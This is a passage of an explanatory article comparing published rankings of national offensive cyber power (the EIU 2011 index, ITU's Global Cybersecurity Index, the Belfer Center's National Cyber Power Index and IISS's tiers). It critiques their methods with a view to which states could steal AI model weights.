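# Rankings and indices of national offensive cyber power

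## What a ranking of offensive cyber power tries to measure

Rankings of national cyber power compare how well states can use computer networks for their own ends, including against other states. Think tanks, university centres and consultancies have published them since 2011. They resemble older tables that compare militaries by tanks, ships and soldiers, but governments keep secret nearly everything that matters about their hackers.

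Readers may want to know which states could break into a well-defended company. This question is particularly important to the developers of leading AI models, because much of what they own consists of files that an intruder could copy. Whether a published ranking can answer it depends partly on how the ranking's terms are defined, since the people who make these rankings use the same few words for different things.

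### Stealing and breaking

An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to steal from, disrupt or destroy another party's systems without permission. Two well-known cases, both mentioned in the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Cyber Power Index*, show the range from spying to destruction. GhostNet, a spy network discovered in 2008, had infiltrated high-value government computers in more than 100 countries. Stuxnet, a virus discovered in 2010, destroyed hundreds of Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

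GhostNet was cyber espionage, which means breaking into systems to copy information, ideally without anyone noticing. Stuxnet was an effects operation, one meant to disrupt, damage or destroy systems or data. Effects operations can be much cruder than Stuxnet. Craig and Valeriano write in *How to Think About a State's Cyber Capabilities* that Russia allegedly flooded Estonian websites with junk traffic until they crashed, to punish Estonia for removing a Soviet statue.

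Some writers use "offensive" only for effects operations. *Offensive cyber operations* (Skingsley, 2023), a study of nine NATO states for the think tank Chatham House, excludes espionage, including the theft of intellectual property. *South Africa as a Continental Cyberpower*, by Duvenage, Bernhardt and von Solms, counts espionage as a form of offensive power. So "strong offensive capability" may mean skill at spying on other governments in one publication and the ability to shut down their electricity in another.

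This difference matters a lot to an AI developer. The weights of a trained AI model are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computers, without paying to train it. Stealing weights is espionage. The owner still has them, nothing stops working, and the thief would prefer that the owner never found out. The thief has to get in, reach the right files and copy them out, all without being noticed, and crashing a country's websites for a week doesn't show that an attacker can do this.

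The two skills overlap, because many destructive operations begin with quiet entry into a network. Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022), in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, observe that Russia's means of gathering intelligence can easily support other aims, especially destruction. Skill at attack is weaker evidence of skill at spying, since flooding a website with traffic requires no entry.

### Power, capability and intent

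Cyber power covers much more than offence. Voo and colleagues define it as a state's effective use of cyber capabilities to achieve its national objectives, of which they list many. Under this definition, a government can add to its cyber power by signing a treaty on conduct in cyberspace or by attacking another country's critical infrastructure.

Capability is what a state can do, and intent is what it shows itself willing to do. The Belfer Center's *Reconceptualizing Cyber Power*, a 2020 primer from the Harvard research centre behind the National Cyber Power Index, cites North Korea as a state that hacks for financial gain. The United States presumably has the capability to rob cryptocurrency exchanges too, but doing so is not its policy. A score that combines capability and intent can therefore rank a willing state above a more capable one.

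Nobody outside a government can directly observe how skilled its hackers are, so researchers use measurable proxies. A typical one is whether a state has a military cyber command. Skingsley cites a 2022 count of 37 states that have set up cyber units or commands, but adds that their mandates and composition differ and that other states may have units they do not acknowledge. A composite index rescales many such indicators, weights them and combines them into one score. The Economist Intelligence Unit, for example, combined 39 indicators into a score of 76.8 out of 100 for Britain.

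Attribution is the judgement, public or private, that a particular state was behind an operation. The US Treasury made one in 2019 when it imposed sanctions on hacking groups it described as North Korean and state-sponsored. Any ranking that uses past operations depends on such judgements, which are often hard to make. According to the Belfer Center's primer, states disguise their part in operations or let others take the blame.

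### Why attack is hard to count

Nigel Inkster, an adviser to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to measure military cyber power* that the Cold War left behind a culture of deterrence in which each side knew roughly what the other had. Cyber tools are harder to observe. They "are not manifest like tanks and guns", as the Belfer Center puts it, and a satellite cannot photograph them as it can a tank. An attacking state has software for breaking into systems, knowledge of flaws that nobody has reported to the manufacturer, and footholds in networks its hackers have already entered, and it has good reason to hide all three.

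Stockpiled cyberweapons also lose their usefulness over time. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* describes a cyberweapon as code that exploits a specific vulnerability on a specific system. The weapon stops working once someone finds and patches the vulnerability, which becomes more likely the longer its owner waits. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that a weapon's useful life depends on the type of vulnerability, access and payload, and on who the attacker and defender are. Smeets concludes that this transience benefits great powers, presumably because they have the resources to replace what they lose. If that is right, a leaked inventory of a country's tools would soon be out of date, and it would be more useful to know how fast the country can make new ones.

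A state's offensive cyber strength also depends on the target. An artillery shell will damage most buildings, but code written for one system may do nothing to another. No single value can describe a state's strength against both a ministry with neglected computers and a company with a large security team. This is a problem for any ranking that gives each state one number, and it directly affects AI developers, who want to know about the hard targets.

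Craig and Valeriano object to getting around the secrecy by judging states on what they have done, arguing that frequent attacks are no sign of high capability. An able state may hold back its best tools, because each use lets rivals study the method and catch up. Attackers also choose methods to suit the job, so a crude operation may only mean that a crude one was enough. Voo and colleagues accept much of this. They judged that public data would not let them measure the technical complexity of attacks, and they note that the most sophisticated operations may never become public.

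American offensive cyber capability is hard to assess from the public record. According to Breaking Defense (2021), IISS judged it to be probably the most developed in the world, though "its full potential remains largely undemonstrated". IISS could not have reached that conclusion by counting known operations.

A confirmed break-in still shows that a state could get into that target at that time, which is more than a staff figure or a strategy paper shows. The record of confirmed break-ins gives a minimum estimate of each state's ability, and it probably underestimates the most careful states the most.

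### Four kinds of publication

Researchers and governments have responded to the secrecy in four main ways.

Some rankings are composite indices. The best known is the Belfer Center's National Cyber Power Index, which covers 30 states. An index is useful because readers can inspect its indicators and argue about the weights. Its weakness is that the available numbers tend to describe laws, schools and industry, because governments publish data on these.

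Others use expert judgement to sort states into tiers. IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assessed 15 states in seven categories, mainly in prose. For example, it calls Britain "a highly capable cyber state" and locates its strengths in the National Cyber Security Centre and in GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Experts can weigh evidence that cannot be quantified, but readers cannot reproduce their reasoning.

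A third group counts known operations. Two American think tanks keep such lists: the Council on Foreign Relations tracks state-sponsored operations since 2005, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies lists significant incidents. These lists include only operations that somebody detected, made public and attributed to a state, so a service that hides its operations poorly will look more active than one of the same size that hides them well.

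Finally, intelligence services make statements about states' cyber capabilities. In January 2017, as Skingsley recounts, American officials told a Senate committee that more than 30 states were developing offensive cyber capabilities. Officials can draw on intercepts and agents that no academic has. But they also have reasons to talk about adversaries and keep quiet about allies, and outsiders can rarely check what they say.

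These publications are less independent of each other than they look. Voo and colleagues use both think tanks' lists in their index, so when the index and the lists agree about a state, they are partly relying on the same evidence. RAND, an American research organisation, instead grades attackers on a five-step scale, based on the skill, money, time and access behind a single operation.

### The index of 2011

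The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the Economist's publisher, made the first prominent index, sponsored by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The index's tables date from August 2011, and Security Today's *New Index Ranks Ability of G20 Nations to Withstand Cyber Attacks* (2012) reported the results the following January. The index covered the 19 countries of the G20 but not the European Union.

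The index defined cyber power as the ability to withstand attacks and to deploy the digital infrastructure that a productive and secure economy needs. The definition did not include the ability to attack others. The analysts scored each country from 0 to 100 in four categories and took a weighted sum. Britain's overall score of 76.8, for example, is the sum of 26.3% of its legal score, 25% of its economic score, 26.3% of its technology score and 22.5% of its industry score.

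| Country (overall rank) | Overall | Law and regulation | Economy and society | Technology infrastructure | Use in industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (1) | 76.8 | 97.3 | 56.0 | 89.1 | 61.4 |
| United States (2) | 75.4 | 97.3 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 62.3 |
| Mexico (11) | 36.3 | 55.6 | 35.5 | 28.1 | 24.1 |
| China (13) | 34.6 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Russia (14) | 31.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 25.5 | 25.0 |

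Mexico finishes above China and Russia. China is well ahead of Mexico on economy and industry and almost level on technology, but it falls behind because it loses about seven points overall on law. One of the five legal indicators is freedom from censorship, where China tied for last place with Saudi Arabia. There is no obvious reason censorship would make a country's hackers less capable, though it may well hold back a digital economy.

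The Belfer Center's team later criticised the index for concentrating on digital infrastructure, giving limited attention to defence, and treating infrastructure only as a strength when it also gives attackers more targets. The team published its own index in 2020 and a second edition in 2022. IISS published its first assessments in 2021 and had covered 25 countries by 2023. Duvenage and colleagues searched the literature for a 2025 conference paper and found only two current instruments with the stated aim of assessing cyber power, the Belfer index and the IISS assessments.

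### A preparedness index that people read as a power ranking

The Global Cybersecurity Index is often mentioned alongside those two. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has published it since 2015. The current, fifth edition is ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024). According to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), data collection for the next edition is scheduled for August to December 2026, and the report is tentatively due in late 2027.

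The index covers 194 countries and measures their commitment to cybersecurity. ITU sends each government a questionnaire and checks the answers against supporting documents. If a government does not reply, ITU fills in the questionnaire from public sources. It asks, for example, whether the country has a data protection law, a national incident response team, a cybersecurity strategy, training courses and international agreements. The questions fall under five pillars (legal, technical, organisational, capacity development and cooperation), each worth 20 points. Within each pillar, ITU multiplies the score for each answer by a weight recommended by outside experts and adds up the results.

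The index adds the pillar scores together, so strength in one pillar makes up for weakness in another. A country with full marks in four pillars and a quarter of the marks in the technical one would score 85, enough for the second of the five tiers. According to ITU, the index also does not measure the quality or impact of what countries do, so a strategy that officials ignore can earn the same credit as one they follow.

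Until this edition, ITU ranked countries from first to last. It moved to tiers on its member states' instructions, and explains that the gaps between scores can be very narrow and carry a margin of error. The ranks could also change sharply. *Leveraging Cyber Power* (Samuel, 2021), a monograph from an Indian defence institute, reports that India went from 24th to 47th and then to 10th within a few years.

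Samuel nonetheless lists the ITU index, alongside the 2011 index, among attempts to rank countries by "cyber power", which is a common misreading of the ITU index. The 2024 results make no sense as a ranking of attackers. The top tier has 46 members, including the United States and Britain but also Tanzania and Rwanda. China, Russia and Israel are in the second tier, Iran is in the third, and North Korea and the Vatican are in the fifth and lowest.

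The index reports governments' answers to questions about their precautions, so none of this is a fault in it. Because it covers national measures, it does not even show how well a particular company defends itself. Duvenage and colleagues use it more carefully, taking South Africa's score of 86.25 as a partial indicator of the country's defensive power and using IISS and the Belfer Center to assess its offensive power.

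## The Belfer Center's National Cyber Power Index

The Belfer Center's National Cyber Power Index covers the ability to attack, unlike the 2011 index and ITU's. It scores 30 states on eight objectives that governments pursue through computer networks, including destroying an adversary's infrastructure and collecting foreign intelligence. The team uses 29 indicators to estimate what each state can do.

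The second edition of the index, published in 2022, was still the latest as of December 2026. The Belfer Center's *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (2025) mentions the 2022 index among the centre's past projects. Most of the ranking's data date from 2021, so the ranking is about five years out of date.

To choose the 30 states in *National Cyber Power Index 2020*, Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020) started with the five that commentators most often call cyber superpowers (the United States, Britain, Israel, China and Russia). They then added states that investigators had linked to hacking groups, and a few that were rumoured to be rising. A shortage of money and public data kept them from adding many more, so the absence of a state such as Pakistan, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates is not evidence about its abilities.

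### The eight objectives

The team drew up most of its objectives by going through the Council on Foreign Relations' list of state operations and asking what each operation was for. The 2022 edition uses these eight:

- surveillance of domestic groups
- national cyber defence
- control of information, at home and abroad
- collection of foreign intelligence for national security
- growth of the country's own technology industry
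- destruction or disabling of an adversary's infrastructure
- influence over international norms and technical standards
- making money

The index spreads offensive cyber operations across several of its objectives. Destruction includes attacks on critical infrastructure and floods of junk traffic against government communications networks, so the category ranges from Stuxnet to fairly crude disruption. Foreign intelligence covers material such as military plans, personnel records and senior officials' messages, but excludes commercially sensitive information.

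The index counts industrial espionage under the objective of growing the technology industry, along with research funding and workforce training. A state that copied a company's model weights to help its own AI industry would be pursuing this objective. The capability score for the objective depends partly on patents and online shopping. China ranks first on it in 2022, which fits its reputation for industrial espionage, but its technology companies and exports could explain much of the result. In the 2020 edition, Voo and colleagues found that 29 states tried to grow their industries by legal means and only three (China, Iran and North Korea) also used illegal ones.

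### From raw data to a score

The indicators come in units that nobody can add together, such as head counts, percentages and points on a scale. The team therefore rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1, using a method called min-max normalisation:

rescaled value = (state's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The state with the lowest value gets 0 and the state with the highest gets 1. Where a high value is bad, as with the share of computers infected by malware, the team reverses the scale. In 2020 a large online population both raised a state's score for domestic surveillance and lowered its score for defence.

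The method is simple, but one extreme value can compress all the other scores into a narrow range. Suppose the smallest military cyber force among the 30 states has 100 staff and the largest has 6,000 (these numbers are invented). A state with 1,000 staff scores 900 ÷ 5,900, or about 0.15. If the largest force then grows to 12,000, a state that still has 1,000 staff scores about 0.08. Voo and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2020 but kept the method because the usual alternative requires indicators that follow a bell curve, and some of theirs do not.

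Next, the team averages the rescaled indicators that belong to an objective:

capability for an objective = sum of its rescaled indicators ÷ number of those indicators

The charts show this on a scale from 0 to 100. The team then multiplies it by an intent score between 0 and 1, which measures how clearly the state has shown that it pursues the objective:

score for an objective = capability × intent

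Finally, the team adds up the objectives:

overall score = sum of the eight objective scores

The chart of overall scores has an axis marked only to 40, while the axes for single objectives go up to 60, so the team seems to have plotted the average of the eight objective scores rather than their sum. This doesn't affect the ranking.

None of these formulas explicitly weights the indicators, but an indicator used for several objectives counts more than once in the total, which gives it more weight. In 2020 the number of state-sponsored attacks counted toward five of the seven objectives, while the age of a state's cyber command counted toward one. Voo and colleagues defend this repetition as a deliberate choice, since the same capability can help with several objectives.

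To test how much its weights mattered, the team recalculated the index in 2020 with every capability weighted equally, and the ranking did not change substantially. That is reassuring about the weights, but it doesn't show that the indicators measure skill at hacking, because nobody has a true ranking to compare them with. The team also found that richer countries tend to score higher, with China as a notable exception.

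### How an outspoken state can overtake a stronger one

Multiplying capability by intent has a large effect on the results. In a hypothetical example, State A has a capability of 80 for destruction and an intent score of 0.4, while State B has a capability of 45 and an intent score of 0.8. State B scores higher, 36 to 32, despite its lower capability.

| State | Capability | Intent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
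| A | 80 | 0.4 | 32 |
| B | 45 | 0.8 | 36 |

State B ranks higher although it has little more than half of A's capability. The team reasons that a state will invest in a capability and use it only if it has a fairly strong wish to do so. Multiplying capability by intent is sensible for judging which states are likely to attack, but it understates what a state with low intent could do. An intent score of 0.4 reduces a state's result by 60% even though its skill is unchanged.

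It also matters where the intent score comes from. For destruction, the 2022 edition lists five questions:

- Do the state's military plans or strategies acknowledge a destructive cyber capability?
- Does its military cyber unit acknowledge one?
- Does its signals intelligence or foreign intelligence agency acknowledge one?
- Has the state pursued the objective in more than one published strategy?
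- Has the Council on Foreign Relations' list attributed at least one such attack to it?

Four of the five questions depend on what a government says in public. A state that talks openly about its cyber forces can answer yes to all four without having attacked anyone. The questions for foreign intelligence are the same, except that "intelligence-gathering" replaces "destructive".

Which of the two states ranks higher depends on the weight of the fifth question, about attributed attacks, and the 2022 edition lists the questions without giving weights. In 2020 an attributed attack made up half of the intent score for most objectives, and a single attack earned all of that half. If all five questions count equally, State A needs two yes answers for its intent score of 0.4, and State B can reach 0.8 on public statements alone. If the 2020 rule still applies, the other four questions share the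 remaining half equally, and one of A's two yes answers is for an attack, then A has an intent of 0.625 and a score of 50, while B has an intent of 0.5 and a score of 22.5.

A known attack also counts twice, because it adds to the attack counts used to measure the state's capability and raises the intent score by which the team multiplies that capability.

### What stands in for the power to destroy

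The 2022 index bases its capability score for destruction on seven indicators. The explanations printed with the indicators identify five of them fairly clearly: two counts of attributed attacks, the age of the state's cyber command, the number of its military cyber staff, and its high-tech exports. The other two are uncertain, but the most likely candidates are the numbers of leading security firms and surveillance vendors, since both kinds of company have skills or tools that an attacker could use.

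The team averages the seven measures equally, so each contributes at most about 14 points out of 100. The two that count attacks contribute at most 29 together, so a state with no known operations can still score up to 71.

**Military cyber staff.** The team counts the people whom public sources report as working in military cyber units. In 2020 Voo and colleagues wrote of these figures that "our overall confidence in the accuracy is low", partly because some states may count the same people in both the military and other agencies. Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of a state's ability to attack. Many people in these units defend networks, and some states keep their best hackers in civilian intelligence agencies, which the figure leaves out. A head count also gives a new recruit and an expert equal weight.

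One indicator scores the age of a state's national cyber command. A state gets 0 if it has no command, 1 if it plans one, and 2, 3 or 4 as the command gets older, reaching 4 after five years. The team noted in 2020 that the indicator does not assess a command's track record. The score is a reasonable sign that a government takes cyber power seriously, but it cannot separate the leading states, since most of those with a command will eventually score 4.

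**High-tech exports** are measured as the share of high-tech goods in a country's manufacturing exports. The argument for including this measure under destruction is that a foreign state may come to depend on the goods, and its capabilities could slow or halt if the exports stopped. That is a form of power, but it works through trade and does not require hacking. The team admitted in 2020 that the figure covers more than information technology and does not show where the intellectual property comes from, so a country that assembles goods designed elsewhere can score well.

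The index counts how many of the world's top 150 cybersecurity firms are headquartered in each state. Such firms train people who could also work on attacks, and a government can hire them. But many of the firms sell protection, including to customers abroad. The printed explanation for the measure is only that more firms mean a larger security industry.

The surveillance vendors indicator counts the surveillance companies that attended selected international arms fairs. It is more closely related to attack than most of the other indicators, because some of these companies sell tools for breaking into phones and computers. But governments can buy such tools from foreign companies, so a state with no vendors of its own may be just as well equipped.

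Two indicators count attributed attacks. One counts operations on the Council on Foreign Relations' list, and the other, new in 2022, counts "high-impact" attacks on the Center for Strategic and International Studies' list. These are the only indicators that record what a state's hackers have done, though both lists miss operations that nobody detected or attributed. An attack is "high-impact" if it hit a government agency or a defence or high-tech company, or if it was an economic crime that caused losses of more than $1 million. A clumsy break-in at a ministry meets this definition, so the second count does not correct the first for skill.

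### What stands in for the ability to spy

The index uses eight indicators to measure capability in foreign intelligence. The explanations clearly connect four of them (both counts of attacks, high-tech exports and surveillance vendors) with spying, but not the other four. In 2020 the index also counted the availability of skilled workers, since an intelligence agency can recruit them.

The index includes high-tech exports here for a different reason. Devices sold abroad may give the exporter's intelligence services access to data on foreign users. That is possible for some products and governments, but the indicator credits all high-tech products equally. This is probably a large part of the reason for some odd results. Singapore ranks third for intelligence capability, ahead of Britain and Israel, and Malaysia ranks 12th, ahead of Germany. Both countries export a lot of electronics, but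 neither has a reputation as a leader in cyber espionage. In 2020, Voo and colleagues described Malaysia as a country that people do not normally associate with cyber power.

None of the indicators for spying or destruction measures how well a state performs against well-defended targets. A count of attacks comes closest, but it includes easy targets as well as difficult ones.

### Estimates for missing data

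The team filled every gap in the dataset with estimates, based on figures from states with a similar population, economy or location, or on indicators close to the missing one.

The team estimated the number of military cyber staff for nine states: Egypt, India, Lithuania, Malaysia, New Zealand, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Vietnam. Its rule required each indicator to have data for at least 21 of the 30 states, which allows at most nine estimates. The size of national standards bodies has ten estimates, which seems to break the rule. The team also estimated the number of surveillance vendors for seven states, including South Korea and Turkey.

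The index ranks Vietnam seventh and North Korea eighth for destructive capability, using estimated staff numbers for both. Estimating North Korea's cyber force from countries with a similar population or wealth is especially doubtful, because North Korea has put far more into hacking than most poor countries. The team may well have used a better proxy, but the report does not give the method for each figure.

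The report had to estimate North Korea's value for every entry on its list. In 2020 the team had asked several experts to assess the country's capabilities, and warned readers to treat its score as a special case. The team also assumed that no North Korean computers were infected with malware, reasoning that hardly anyone there is online. Because fewer infections mean a better score on this defence indicator, the assumption gives North Korea the best possible mark.

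### Who comes out on top

The overall top ten for the two editions are as follows.

| Rank | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China |
| 3 | United Kingdom | Russia |
| 4 | Russia | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Netherlands | Australia |
| 6 | France | Netherlands |
| 7 | Germany | South Korea |
| 8 | Canada | Vietnam |
| 9 | Japan | France |
| 10 | Australia | Iran |

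The top four will surprise few people, but the rankings within each objective are more surprising and matter more to readers interested in attack. The next table gives the 2022 positions of selected states, in the order the charts list them.

| State | Destruction: capability | Destruction: intent | Destruction: score | Intelligence: capability | Intelligence: intent | Intelligence: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
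| United States | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Russia | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Australia | 26 | 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Iran | 5 | 8 | 5 | 25 | 13 | 18 |
| North Korea | 8 | 6 | 6 | 29 | 17 | 25 |
| Spain | 17 | 11 | 12 | 21 | 1 | 12 |
| Singapore | 13 | 22 | 21 | 3 | 24 | 13 |
| Israel | 23 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Brazil | 9 | 28 | 24 | 24 | 28 | 28 |

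A difference of two or three places in these rankings probably means nothing. The charts place one state above another even when their scores are equal. For making money, 26 states have no score, and the chart lists them in reverse alphabetical order, from the United States in fifth place to Australia in last. Ties are also likely in the intent scores, which mostly come from a few yes-or-no answers. The report is inconsistent in places too. Its top ten puts South Korea ahead of Vietnam, but the chart puts Vietnam ahead. The text ranks Ukraine sixth for overall intent, but the chart ranks it ninth.

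The gaps are much larger for destruction. Brazil ranks ninth in capability, ahead of Britain (16th), Israel (23rd) and Australia (26th). It is hard to find a reason to believe this. The report does not explain Brazil's position, but a state can score points on five of the seven indicators without any sign that it has ever attacked anyone.

Adding intent then changes the order. Britain, which has the highest intent score for destruction, rises from 16th to fourth. Australia, which has the second highest, rises from 26th to 13th, while Brazil falls from ninth to 24th. Australia and Brazil are a real example of the hypothetical States A and B. The final order is more plausible than the order by capability, but for a bad reason, since Britain and Israel rank near the top largely because of their intent scores, which partly reflect their public acknowledgements. The capability scores still place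 both countries below Malaysia.

For foreign intelligence, Spain comes first in intent and China about 15th. Spain came third in 2020 because, according to Voo and colleagues, its military and intelligence agencies had both declared that they gather intelligence by cyber means and had been seen doing it. China's government admits to much less, and in 2020 its official position was that it opposed all forms of cyberattack. This intent ranking therefore mostly reflects how candid governments are.

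Russia ranks only tenth for foreign intelligence, behind Canada and South Korea, and North Korea ranks 25th, behind India and Ukraine. Their scores reflect little openness and weak results on economic proxies, neither of which makes a state's spies less skilled.

### What changed between the editions

The 2022 edition added an eighth objective, making money. The team had wanted to include it in 2020 but could not find enough data. The index measures this objective by counting operations with a financial aim, and only China, Iran, North Korea and Vietnam scored above zero. This is one reason Iran rose from 22nd to 10th overall.

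The number of capability indicators rose from 27 to 29. The team dropped broadband speed, mobile speed, the supply of skilled workers and the existence of a published military cyber doctrine. It added the second count of attacks, but most of the additions, such as the size of national standards bodies and a measure of how well the public understands cyber risks, have little to do with attack.

According to the report, Vietnam rose from 20th to eighth, South Korea from 16th to seventh and Ukraine from 29th to 12th, although the 2020 chart shows Ukraine in 25th place. Vietnam rose because its intent ranking went from 16th to third, while its capability hardly changed.

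The movements in destructive capability are even larger. Between the 2020 and 2022 charts, Britain fell from fifth to 16th, Israel from 12th to 23rd and Estonia from ninth to 25th, while Iran rose from 19th to fifth. Britain can't have lost that much ability in two years. One likely cause is the removal of the indicator for military doctrine, which had served only this objective and favoured states that publish their doctrine. A country's position depends heavily on the choice of indicators, since replacing a few can move it eleven places.

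### The case for a broad measure

Voo and colleagues give the top rank to the most "comprehensive" cyber power, meaning the state that combines intent and capability across the most objectives. They did not aim to rank attackers, and they call destruction the "traditional, but narrow and misleading" idea of cyber power. They wrote in 2020 that news coverage concentrates on dramatic attacks by a handful of states and so misses most of what governments do through computer networks.

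In the foreword to the 2020 edition, Eric Rosenbach, the centre's co-director and a former Pentagon official, used North Korea as an example. It is weak in many areas of cyber power, though many people would call it a serious cyber threat to the United States and conclude that its cyber power is great. This is a fair point about cyber power as a whole, because a government that can rob a bank through the internet but has no technology industry and no say in technical standards lacks much of what the term covers.

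The same breadth makes the overall rank a poor guide to offensive power. Destruction and foreign intelligence are two of the eight objectives, so together they can supply at most a quarter of the highest possible total. A state could score zero on both and still rank respectably. In 2020 the team advised readers with a specific question to look at single objectives, and at capability and intent separately. This is good advice for assessing attack, but the reader must then rely on the destruction score, which has the problems the team itself acknowledged.

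### What the authors' caveats do to the score for destruction

Secrecy is the limitation that affects the rankings most. Voo and colleagues write that states that choose to be opaque will rank too low, and they suspect this of China, Iran, Israel and North Korea in particular. In 2020 they wrote that such states would be "vastly under-ranked" and called Israel's low position an anomaly.

For destruction, secrecy lowers both the capability and intent scores, which are multiplied together. A state with a true capability of 80 and a true intent of 0.8 should score 64. If secrecy hides a quarter of its capability and lowers its intent score to 0.5, the published score is 60 × 0.5, or 30, less than half the true figure. The National Cyber Power Index also notes that Western democracies have begun to publish more about their military cyber forces, sometimes as a deterrent. This raises their scores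 further above those of states that stay silent.

Outside experts complained that the first edition gave a crude attack the same credit as a highly sophisticated one. The second edition does too, because public data on sophistication is lacking, and its capability score for destruction is based on the number of attacks rather than the skill behind them. Ten floods of junk traffic against government networks would add ten to a state's count, while an operation like Stuxnet would add one, so a state that carries out a few sophisticated attacks will score below one that carries out many crude ones.

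The National Cyber Power Index 2022 also says that a fall in rank does not mean a fall in power. It attributes most such falls to new public information about other states. Russia overtook Britain in 2022 largely because the public record of Russia's destructive and commercial operations had grown. Differences in the destruction scores between the two editions should therefore not be read as a trend. A state's score can change because a journalist exposed an old operation, because another state's figures widened the scale, or because the team replaced an indicator.

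The team was also limited by language. It searched in English and, with translation software, in each country's own language, and it relied on English translations of some national strategies. It expected Iran, Israel and North Korea to rank lower as a result. Four of the five intent questions for destruction depend on finding public statements, so a state whose government has been open can still lose points if the team missed a document.

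The National Cyber Power Index also leaves out hackers who work with a government without belonging to it. Russia has no score for making money, which the index calls an anomaly because several well-known ransomware gangs reportedly operate from there. The index describes cooperation with criminal groups as part of how the Russian state uses cyber power, but does not count it. The 2020 edition also warned that it did not count mercenary groups in China, Russia and elsewhere that had carried out devastating attacks. If a state relies on such groups for disruptive attacks, its score for destruction will be too low unless somebody traces the attacks to the government.

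## The IISS net assessments and their three tiers

*Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, which IISS published in June 2021, assesses 15 countries individually in seven categories and places each in one of three tiers. Unlike the Belfer Center's index, which can use only quantifiable data, the IISS study has no formula, so its researchers could give a leaked document more weight than a staffing figure if they thought that was justified.

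The 15 countries include every member of the Five Eyes, an English-speaking intelligence alliance, except New Zealand: the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. IISS added three capable allies of theirs (France, Israel and Japan), four states that the alliance regards as threats (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), and four at an earlier stage of development (India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam). It judged all of them in these categories:

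- the state's strategy and its military doctrine
- who governs and commands its cyber forces
- its core cyber-intelligence capability, meaning how well it gathers intelligence through computer networks and makes use of it
- how much its economy and armed forces gain from digital technology, and how exposed this leaves them
- how well it protects its networks and recovers from attacks
- its influence on international cyber policy
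- its offensive capability

Spying falls mainly under core cyber-intelligence capability. The chapter on Britain, for example, covers GCHQ's interception and code-breaking in that category and offensive operations separately. A reader interested in file theft needs to look at both categories.

According to the South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace*, the researchers used government documents, other open sources and interviews with experts. IISS also cites Britain's first place in the 2018 edition of ITU's index, which measures governments' commitments rather than their results, as evidence that the country's defences work. In OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*, the intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello complains that IISS did not set out its assumptions, such as which public accusations against states it had accepted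 as true. This matters especially for offence, because an assessment of a state's hackers depends heavily on which operations the assessor attributes to them.

Greg Austin, one of the study's authors, described the project in a January 2020 interview that Strategic Study India (2020) republished. The project, then called Measuring Coercive Cyber Power, aimed to understand the economic, scientific, technological and organisational foundations of cyber power. The team had completed 13 country studies, and Austin already thought the United States was "miles ahead" of everyone else. A focus on foundations naturally gives industry and universities a lot of weight, and they turned out to be central to the project's best-known conclusion.

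### What a tier reveals about offence

IISS defines the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Requirement | States |
|---|---|---|
| One | World-leading strengths in all seven categories | United States |
| Two | World-leading strengths in some of the categories | Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Three | Strengths or potential strengths in some categories, but significant weaknesses in others | India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea, Vietnam |

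A state's weakest category determines whether it can enter the IISS's Tier One. A state with the best hackers in the world cannot rise above Tier Two if it has poor defences or little diplomatic influence. In the Belfer Center's index, by contrast, a state can make up for poor defences by scoring well elsewhere.

A country's tier therefore supports a definite conclusion about its offensive capability only in the case of the United States. A Tier Two state has world-leading strengths in some areas, but these may be intelligence, defence or diplomacy. The South China Morning Post and Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* report IISS remarks on offence that vary widely within each tier.

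| State | Tier | Judgement on offence |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Two | Significant capability |
| Russia | Two | Increasingly sophisticated campaigns, but the best wartime tools have not been a priority |
| Canada | Two | Still has work to do |
| Iran | Three | Wide and fairly successful use of simpler techniques; lacks the means for sophisticated ones |
| North Korea | Three | Fairly basic techniques; cannot mount sustained or sophisticated operations |
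| India | Three | Regional focus |
| Malaysia | Three | Has yet to develop an offensive capability |
| Japan | Three | Cannot develop one, for constitutional reasons |

Tier Three includes both North Korea, whose hackers have drawn American sanctions, and Japan, which according to IISS has no way of building an offensive force. Knowing that a country is in Tier Three is therefore little help in identifying likely attackers.

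The low placing of Iran and North Korea also depends on what the researchers counted. In the 2020 interview, Austin called the two countries "bit-players" because they cause great damage only every couple of years and show no strong pattern in their activity apart from espionage. His argument rests on how often they attack, so Craig and Valeriano's warning applies to it, because a state that attacks rarely may still be able to attack well. Breaking Defense reported IISS's view of North Korea alongside that of In-Bum Chun, a retired South Korean general who has called the country a cyber superpower.

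Assigning the tiers also involves some discretion. TRT World's *Which country is the world’s leading cyber power?* (2021) describes Japan's high-tech industry as world-leading, yet Japan is in Tier Three. This is probably because industry is only part of one category, but the published rule does not specify how strong a state must be across a category before the strength counts.

### How IISS judged Britain

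The chapter on Britain shows how the researchers judged offensive cyber power. They concede that the need for secrecy leaves little evidence of actual capability, and then collect what there is.

Much of it comes from ministers, who have stated that Britain is prepared to use cyber capabilities against terrorists, serious criminals and other hostile actors, and that its armed forces will use them in war. In 2018 Britain became one of only three countries to acknowledge having used offensive capabilities, along with the United States and Australia. These statements establish that Britain has some capability and is willing to use it, but not how good the capability is.

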